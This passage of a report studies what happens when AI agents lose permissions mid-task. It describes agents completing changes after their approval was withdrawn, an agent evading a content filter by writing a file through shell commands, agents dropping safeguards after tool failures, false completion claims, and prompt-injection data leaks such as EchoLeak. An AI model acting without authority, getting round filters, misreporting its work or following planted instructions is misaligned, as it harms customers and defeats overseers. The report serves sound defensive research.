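Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents adjust on their own when they lose authority partway through a task. He gave five models 18 invented office and software tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record or service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions it was given under, still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. He ran each task twice, with a different event of this kind each time, which makes 36 runs per model for each way of signalling the event.

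In some runs, the agent received no signal of the permission change. In others, it received a factual notice of the change along with the result of its preparation. In a third set, it had a tool to check the status of its approval at any time. The table shows how many runs finished the task by making an unauthorised change when the receiving service did not prevent it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
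|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's cyber misuse filter blocked many requests, and the remaining runs aren't a random sample.

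The numbers without a signal are high partly because the agents' ordinary reading tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But even among those 14, GPT finished without authority in eight runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in six of the 11 runs that its provider answered. The agents had looked once, early in the task, and didn't look again before acting.

A notice worked far better, and most of the agents that received one either stopped or found an authorised way to finish. Qwen failed 15 times, but in 12 of those cases it had requested the write in the same response as the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Across 22 pairs of Qwen runs that were identical until the notice arrived, unauthorised completions fell from 14 without the notice to three with it.

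The status tool helped GPT most, because GPT used it to check its approval after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet checked in 12 of 36, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22. Fable checked in 13 of its 27 answered runs, Gemma in 6 of 36 and Qwen in none, and the tool made little difference to those three. An operator who demotes an agent should therefore notify it of the change rather than rely on it to check.

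The tasks were artificial, and each ran once per condition. The agents kept their tools throughout, so the results apply most directly to a demotion in which the harness still offers tools that the agent is no longer allowed to use.

In a more realistic test, agents fixed old bugs in a Python library and published the result. Their instructions named a command for checking approval and told them to publish to a separately approved staging area (a place for trial releases) if they lost approval for production. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs with a release service that didn't check approvals and four with one that did. The owner silently withdrew the production approval in all of these runs. The agents published to production in all 12 runs without the check. The service that checked approvals blocked them in all 12 of its runs, after which they published to staging in 11 and stopped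 in one. No agent had asked about the approval before first trying to publish. A refusal can redirect a capable agent to permitted work, at least if its instructions say what that work is. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, even in runs where nothing changed, so the test shows little about them.

Santos-Grueiro also found that a standard way of grading agents does not detect this error. He took three retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew the agent's authority immediately before its first change to the database. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the change anyway in all three of their runs, and the official scorer gave them full credit. The scorer compares only the final state of the database, so a company that used one like it in its own tests would miss the same failure.

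### What agents do when a tool stops working

A demotion may look to the agent like a tool that has suddenly broken. The agent might retry, look for a workaround, stop, or falsely report success.

Retrying is the most harmless of these, though it wastes time. Agyemang and colleagues describe an agent that was writing a technical report in April 2026. A content filter mistook part of the text for a secret key and rejected the file without giving a reason. The agent submitted the same text five more times over about two minutes, then wrote the file piece by piece with shell commands, which the filter didn't inspect. If the operator had meant to stop the agent from writing files, the agent would have undone the demotion without knowing about it.

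Sophos, a security software firm, reports similar behaviour on its customers' computers, where agents whose commands fail keep trying different tools and techniques until something works. In one case, its software blocked OpenAI's Codex from using one system program to download an installer. Codex then tried a different program, which the software also blocked.

Ma and colleagues measured how often agents drop a safeguard after a failure. Their tasks required a protective step before a sensitive one, such as backing up a file before changing it. They counted a downgrade whenever an agent carried on without the protection after a tool failed. Agents did this in 41 of 249 runs in which the failures affected the protective step, and in 9 of 247 runs in which failures occurred at random. Part of the difference is because random failures affected the protective step less often. In 39 of the 50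 downgraded runs, the agent still completed the task, so the customer or manager would have seen nothing wrong.

About a third of runs with no injected failure also lacked the required protection, because some models skipped it from the start. Telling agents that the protection was missing didn't reliably stop them. In a follow-up experiment, they carried on without it in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported that it was missing.

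Enforcement outside the model did help. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, Ma and colleagues recorded 97 losses of protection, all in the third of runs without enforcement, as one would expect if the gate covers every route to the sensitive operation. When tools failed and the gate only blocked unsafe steps, GPT-4o mini completed nine of 35 tasks. When the model also received an explanation from the software of what was missing and how to obtain it, it completed 21 of 33, all with protection intact. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Two other models gained little, one of them because it already completed nearly everything. The agents had the same tools in both conditions, so the improvement came largely from the guidance. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

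### False claims of completion

An agent that can't issue a refund may still write "I've refunded your $80". This is worse for the customer than an open refusal, because the customer stops asking for the money.

Agyemang and colleagues saw a simple form of this when they asked models to count the errors in a long server log. Gemma 3, a small model running on a local computer, called a tool that returned basic information about the file, then reported error counts without having read the file. Another small model, from Apple, described how a program could do the job but never called a tool. Each small model had only one trial, and the larger models in the same benchmark mostly did the work or ran out of turns, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would invent a refund.

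A demotion can also make an agent's earlier statement false. At 14:04:02 the agent might tell the customer that the refund is on its way, which is reasonable because the payment is approved and queued. Three seconds later the operator demotes the agent, and the payment never goes out. The statement remains in the conversation, and the model may repeat it if the customer asks again.

The harness has a log of every tool call and its result, so it can catch many of these errors without judging the model's honesty. If the agent's reply mentions a refund and the log contains no successful payment, the harness can hold the reply or add a correction. The company can make this safer still by having the payment system send all refund confirmations and instructing the agent never to confirm a payment itself.

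### Offering an alternative with the refusal

Several research groups have tested refusals that tell the agent what to do instead. In *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), the software around the agent tracks where data comes from and goes, blocks calls that break a policy, and returns feedback that directs the agent towards a safe way to continue. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence.

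*RAIL Guard* (2026) looked at whether an agent that receives safety feedback simply switches to a different unsafe call. This didn't happen in any of 31 attempts to revise a plan, and overall task completion stayed about the same. With so few attempts, a true rate of up to about 9% could still produce no cases. The result seems to conflict with what Sophos saw, but these agents were given an explanation, while the Sophos case involved a block without one.

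Check Point, a security company that sells agent controls, promotes this approach under the name "agentic steering". According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, Check Point compared offering an agent a safe alternative with just blocking the dangerous action. The company says offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. ETN gives no figures, and the experiment was done in a research setting, so the claim needs independent confirmation, though it is consistent with the results of Summers and of Ma and their colleagues.

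As an exception, Check Point would immediately stop an agent that an outsider has taken over. Suggesting an alternative, which helps an agent that is trying to do its job, may show a hijacked agent what it can still misuse.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a second model to inspect each plan and return feedback before a tool runs. This guidance also takes time, because every check requires another model call and each correction requires the agent to plan again. An operator who demotes an agent can avoid most of this extra work by explaining the change once in a notice, since they know in advance which tools the agent will lose.

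### What to tell the agent and the user

The harness should notify the agent of its demotion in the next message the agent processes, and again whenever the agent calls a withdrawn tool. The software built by Agyemang and colleagues is a good model for refusing these calls. It returns an error with a type, a likely reason, a suggested action and the number of retries left, and refuses further attempts once the retries run out. That limit would have ended the episode with the rejected report much sooner.

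A notice to the support agent might read: "You can no longer issue refunds, credits or discounts. Trying again will not work. The $80 refund in this conversation has not been paid, and staff will review it today. You can still look up orders and answer questions."

The sentence about what still works matters because a bare warning can make a model too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models could only commit or abort an action and couldn't check anything further. GPT correctly aborted nearly all the actions that carried a warning, but also all 54 that were in order. A support agent that reacted this way would stop answering ordinary questions, and the company would lose the benefit of keeping it running.

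The notice should come through a channel that carries no text from customers or documents. Otherwise an outsider could plant a message saying that the agent has its refund power back. The agent might then promise refunds, even if the payment system rejected every attempt to issue them.

Somebody also has to take over the unfinished work. An agent in read-only mode can't open a ticket, so the harness should put each unfinished action in a staff queue as part of the demotion. Agyemang and colleagues use a handoff note for interrupted tasks that records what is complete, what is blocked, the next steps and the last known good state of each file. A similar note for the refund would record that a staff member approved $80 at 14:04:00, that the order already says "refunded", and that no payment has left. Whoever approved the refund should hear about it too, or they will assume the customer has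 the money. PointGuard AI includes the operators of dependent systems among the people to alert.

Customers need to know what happened to their request more than they need to know about the agent's permissions. If the payment didn't go out, the company can say, "Your $80 refund has not been paid yet. A member of staff will review it today, and you don't need to ask again." If the provider hasn't replied, the message should say the company is checking, because either "paid" or "not paid" could be wrong. Some customers will have closed the chat by then. A read-only agent can't email them, so the company has to send the correction from another system.

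## What harm can an agent still do when it can only read and answer?

An agent in read-only mode can still look up private records and write text that people and other programs use. Gartner calls this level of autonomy "Observe", describes its risk as "limited primarily to data exposure and output accuracy", and recommends lightweight controls. But Gartner assumes that only the person who asked sees the output. A support agent's answers often end up in records that other software reads, so a third risk is that the agent influences systems that can still act.

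### Wrong answers that people act on

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and didn't get the difference back. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

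The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a company that owes a customer a duty of care must pay if it carelessly makes a misleading statement and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which it calculated as the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

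The ruling has little formal authority. The legal magazine Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. In an email to a private law discussion list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier law, which already made companies liable for their pre-programmed automated tools.

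The tribunal's reasoning also has limits. It required reasonable care, so a company isn't automatically liable for every wrong answer. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, and a company that produced such terms might do better. A prominent warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might also have given Moffatt a reason to check its answer. The case concerned a customer on a public website, so it doesn't settle what happens when an employee relies on an internal agent.

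Even so, the case closely resembles the routine work of a demoted support agent. Once the agent loses its refund tool, it explains the refund rules instead, and Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about that kind of rule. With full autonomy, a payment system that enforces the company's policy might reject an improper refund moments after the agent promised it, exposing the error. In read-only mode, the customer may not find out for weeks. A company that demoted its agent for misapplying the refund policy also knows that the agent gets the policy wrong, so it would probably find it harder to show that it took reasonable care over the agent's answers.

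Wrong answers usually cost the company less than wrong refunds could. Suppose the invented support agent gives 600 answers an hour and gets 1% of them wrong. If two of those six customers act on the error, at a cost to the company of $80 each, it loses $160 an hour. The refund tool pays out about $8,000 an hour (100 refunds averaging $80), so removing it still makes sense if the agent is issuing refunds wrongly. But the $160 hourly loss continues for as long as the agent stays in read-only mode, and no staff review the answers. The harness can reduce this loss by answering refund questions with the company's approved wording instead of letting the model paraphrase the policy.

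### How private data leaks without a write permission

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an outsider can steal data through any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text that an outsider can get the model to read, such as an email or a web page. The model can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions in that text, so it may follow both.

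None of the three conditions requires permission to change a record. A leak can work like this:

1. An outsider plants an instruction in an email or document that the agent will later read.
2. An authorised user asks the agent a question, and the agent looks up private data and also reads the planted text.
3. Following the planted instruction, the agent puts a link or image in its answer, with some of the private data written into the web address.
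4. The user's browser requests the image from the outsider's server, and the outsider reads the data in the server's log.

The agent only wrote an answer, and the browser sent the information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the same thing can happen when an agent opens a web page itself, because websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. A programmer would classify opening a page as a read, but the request also carries information out of the company.

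Meta proposes a similar rule for people who build agents, the "Agents Rule of Two". Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". Either power in the last property is enough to meet it, so an agent with all three properties still has all three if its operator stops it from changing records but lets it load web pages.

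Sometimes the outsider is the person in the chat, and the agent can leak data just by answering. If the support agent can look up any order, a customer might persuade it to reveal a stranger's address. Read-only mode doesn't reduce this risk, so the order system has to restrict each lookup to the signed-in customer's records.

### EchoLeak and later cases

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files, had a flaw that could leak private data through its answers. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and add an image to its answer, with private data in the image's address. The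 employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything. The attack worked even though Copilot couldn't send emails on its own.

According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw exposed whatever the employee's Copilot could reach, potentially including Outlook emails, stored files and Teams chat history. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US standards institute NIST. Both rated the effect on confidentiality as high and found that an attack needed no action by the user. Their scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component and NIST didn't.

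Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks promptly by closing the route the data leaves through. But a company that assembles its own agent from several suppliers' tools has to find and close these routes itself.

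Researchers kept finding leaks in 2026. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that could expose emails, security codes and confidential files after a single click on a malicious link. Varonis, the security firm that found it, called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 (medium) because the attack needed that click. Microsoft has fixed it. In ChatGPT, Check Point's researchers found that data could leave through the lookups that computers make to find a website's numerical address, a channel that an operator listing an agent's outward channels could easily have overlooked. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* dates OpenAI's fix to 20 February.

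Varonis also found CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Copilot that Microsoft patched by August. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack relied partly on planting text in the assistant's persistent memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Saving a memory is a write, but it may not appear in the operator's list of tools. A demoted agent could therefore lose access to every business system and still store an outsider's instruction for its next conversation.

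By contrast, read-only mode would have stopped a leak through Google's assistant Gemini. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how an outsider could hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini followed the instructions and summarised the user's private meetings in a new calendar event. In many companies' set-ups, the outsider could read that event. A read-only agent could not have created it, because that required write permission. Google has since fixed the flaw.

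Researchers reported all of these flaws and vendors fixed them, so these cases show how data can get out but not much about how often criminals steal it this way. The victims might not notice a leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured network traffic instead of reading the agent's answers, and found that sensitive information could leave through the agent's tool calls without appearing in its output. Tests that inspect only the output would miss this, so an operator who reads a demoted agent's conversations and finds nothing wrong can't rule out a leak.

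### Cutting the outward channel

Some products now offer a mode that restricts network access as well as writes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network while the model browses. It also turns off ChatGPT's agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis, and restricts images in answers. Willison (2026) welcomed the design and linked it to his three conditions.

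OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the external communication that read-only mode tends to leave open. Users choose it as a precaution, whereas an operator demotes an agent after a fault, but its restrictions would also suit a demotion. Planted text can still reach the model, and the setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that such text may cause a wrong answer.

The mode also has gaps that an operator would need to check. It doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On organisation-managed accounts, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI considers read actions in a trusted app less risky than write actions for leaking data, but warns that read actions can still supply the data an attacker wants. It advises against even read actions in untrusted apps. A lookup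 sends the app's owner a query, which could contain private data.

For the support agent, the operator could start by having the chat window display plain text and refuse to load images from addresses the model wrote. The computer that runs the harness should then connect only to the systems the agent needs. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) recommend network controls or sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks. They also point out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

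Approving whole websites is a weaker defence. An approved site may redirect the request to another site, and EchoLeak got around a list of approved sites by passing its request through a Microsoft service on the list. OpenAI's link protection instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI compiles without access to users' conversations. If the address isn't there, the software asks the user before opening it or tells the agent to try another site. Such a check would also flag a parcel-tracking link, because each customer gets a different one. The harness could build that link from the order record, so the model never writes the address.

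### Harm passed on through other agents

A demoted agent can still do harm by getting an agent that has kept its tools to act for it, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a household system, where a malicious search agent with no tool for unlocking doors broadcast messages that got a trusted smart-lock agent to act on its behalf. The search agent's designer had given it harmful instructions, but the researchers found that text planted by an outsider could also trigger this kind of attack.

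*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a task that requires only reading leads to a payment. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its call. The service can confirm who is calling, but it can't detect that the request began as text in an outsider's email.

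Agents may accept such requests because they can trust messages from other agents without verifying the sender's authority (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

A demoted agent that can't message other agents may still cause them to act if they read what it writes. Suppose an operator withdraws a support agent's refund tool, but the support software still saves every conversation, and a billing agent reads the closed ones each hour and pays any refund the company promised. If the support agent tells a customer, "Your order qualifies for a full refund," the customer gets the money, even though the support agent never called a tool or messaged the billing agent.

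To prevent this, the operator needs a list of the programs that read the agent's answers as well as the tools it can call. During the demotion, the billing agent could stop using those conversations or require a staff member's approval for each refund. A longer-term fix is to attach the limits of the original request to anything one agent passes to another, so that the finance agent in the invoice example would see that it had authority only to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a demotion must also interrupt agents already working on a delegated task.

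Even a full shutdown may not prevent all of this harm. If an agent has started other agents to do parts of its work, they may keep running after it stops, as what the same paper calls "orphaned instances". The billing agent could also act on a saved conversation after the support agent has been shut down. An operator who shuts down an agent because an outsider has taken control of it should therefore also stop any agents it started and hold its recent output.

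### What each mode removes

The table covers the modes in their usual setup, without extra network controls. "Removes" means that a mode prevents new harm, since no mode can recover leaked data or correct an answer that a customer has already read.

| Residual harm | Read-only mode | Draft-only mode | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people act on | Doesn't remove it, because customers still get answers that nobody has reviewed | Doesn't remove it; staff review the drafts and may miss errors, and nobody reviews the direct answers | Removes it |
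| Disclosure of private data | Removes leaks that need a write or send tool, but leaves those through answers, links, images and lookups | Removes direct sending by the agent, but leaves the same routes as read-only mode and adds a risk that staff send a draft containing private data | Removes leaks through the agent itself, but not through helpers that keep running |
| Influence on other systems | Removes direct requests if the operator also withdraws messaging, but leaves any output that other systems read | Leaves the same output and adds drafts, which another agent might read and act on | Removes new output from the agent, but saved output and running helpers can still cause harm |

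## Do people who review an agent's drafts catch its mistakes?

Reviewers often miss more of an agent's mistakes than they catch. In the experiment that most resembles draft-only mode, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies an AI had drafted for them. A wrong refund costs the company the same amount whether the agent pays it or a staff member pays it on the agent's advice, so the safety of draft-only mode depends on how well reviewers catch mistakes.

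Automation bias and approval fatigue both weaken that review. Automation bias can lead people to trust a machine's suggestion even over evidence that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. In approval fatigue, people answer so many approval requests that they lose attention and click "approve" without reading. Gartner associates it with agents that act after approval, but someone working through a long queue of drafts could easily suffer from it too.

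### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug.

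At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' summary, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A second summary, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one of the 20 corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI.

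These figures imply that, for each error, at least one doctor in five edited the draft and still left the error in. A company therefore can't assume that staff who change a draft have checked its facts. The study included only 20 doctors. All of them worked with drafts, so it doesn't show how often they would have made similar mistakes unaided.

Experienced reviewers catch more mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share rated correctly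 fell from 82% to 46%.

Studies of ordinary clinical work are more encouraging. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live trials also used few drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. Clinicians evidently don't send whatever the AI writes, but neither result shows how many errors they caught. A clinician can also ignore a draft and write their own reply more easily than a support team can ignore a queue of refunds.

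### Why mostly good drafts lead to less checking

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. People who use AI at work describe the same thing. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed its automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Many had done some checking, but it was too general to reveal the defect, or they misread evidence of it. Most of a support agent's errors are likely to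 be hidden, since a refund of the wrong amount looks much like any other refund.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a reliable agent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. A reviewer minimises total time, including time lost later to missed errors, by checking only if the agent's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the number of minutes lost to a missed error and *R* is the number of minutes it takes to fix one during the review.

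With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600), that threshold is about 0.85%. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about nine minutes on each and would catch 83% of the errors. But a reviewer who believes that only 0.5% are wrong won't check at all. (A wrong $80 refund costs a company much less than 600 minutes of work, so a shorter check would make sense there.)

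In the model, the agent's accuracy doesn't affect the share of drafts that go out with an error, as long as the reviewer has reason to check. As the agent improves, the reviewer checks less, so the improvement only saves the company time.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment included no people. Still, an operator who demotes an agent knows that it has just made serious mistakes, and the reviewers may not. The operator can easily tell them what went wrong and how often.

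### What approval prompts show

Coding agents provide the most data on approvals, because many of them ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

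Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

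Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so they need independent confirmation. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

People who don't work in software did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They may have approved some of the unrequested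 actions on purpose. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with "allow", "ask" or "never" as the options. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and most of the rest went ahead because a participant approved them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

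Many people eventually stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. A support agent's prompt that reads "Issue refund for this order?" has the same weakness if it doesn't show the amount.

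### How many errors get through

The number of wrong actions that go out each hour equals the number of drafts times the share that are wrong times the share of errors that reviewers miss. In the invented support example, the agent drafts 300 record changes and 100 refunds an hour, or 400 drafts in total. If 5% are wrong, 20 wrong actions would go out each hour without review. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, eight would still go out.

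| Share of errors caught | Wrong actions per hour | Where a similar rate occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | No review |
| 14% | 17 | Testers shown one dangerous command (Anthropic) |
| 33% | 13 | Doctors reviewing drafted replies (Biro and colleagues) |
| 60% | 8 | People approving each of an assistant's actions (Yan) |
| 80% | 4 | Invented for comparison |
| 95% | 1 | Invented for comparison |

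The experiments used very different tasks, so the table shows a range of possible results, not a forecast for refunds. A support team might also do worse than some of these reviewers because it would see errors less often. Four of the 18 replies in the doctors' study were faulty, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's went too far. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, and they caught the smallest share.

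A more accurate agent may not help if reviewers check its drafts less carefully as a result. If an agent writes 400 drafts an hour, cutting its error rate from 5% to 2.5% reduces the number of wrong drafts from 20 to 10. But if reviewers then catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%, eight wrong actions go out each hour, as many as before.

The company can't measure the catch rate by counting approvals. If reviewers never reject a correct draft, perfect reviewers would approve 95% of the 400 drafts, those who catch 60% of the errors would approve 97%, and those who read nothing would approve all of them. Anthropic's 97% approval rate would therefore be consistent with fairly good review if about 5% of the commands were bad, and the experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence of how carefully people were reading. For the same reason, a high approval rate is weak evidence that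 an agent deserves its permissions back. A company can measure the catch rate directly by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop, as long as it can withdraw any they miss before those drafts reach a customer.

### What helps reviewers catch more

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to give them the facts they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

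The researchers gave each of four groups a different screen:

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

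Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen only reorganised the facts in the full log, and the study was too small to establish that this reduced unsafe approvals further. Reorganising the facts also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved seven of 30.

If the rates in the first and last rows of the table applied to the 400 drafts, the better screen would reduce wrong actions from 11 an hour to about five. But reviewers would also refuse about 54 correct drafts an hour instead of 32, and each decision would take twice as long, so the company may need more reviewers. The actual numbers would probably differ, because half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, and reviewers who expect few errors may approve more drafts, both correct and wrong.

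For a refund, the equivalent screen would show the amount, the price the customer paid, any earlier refunds on the order and the policy rule that applies. These facts should come from the business systems, not the agent's summary, because the summary can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza, read in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

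A display can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. Researchers ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how an agent that uses a web browser should present its work. A summary of the task's requirements helped people find the most errors, and a flowchart of the agent's steps helped least. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then built a new display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

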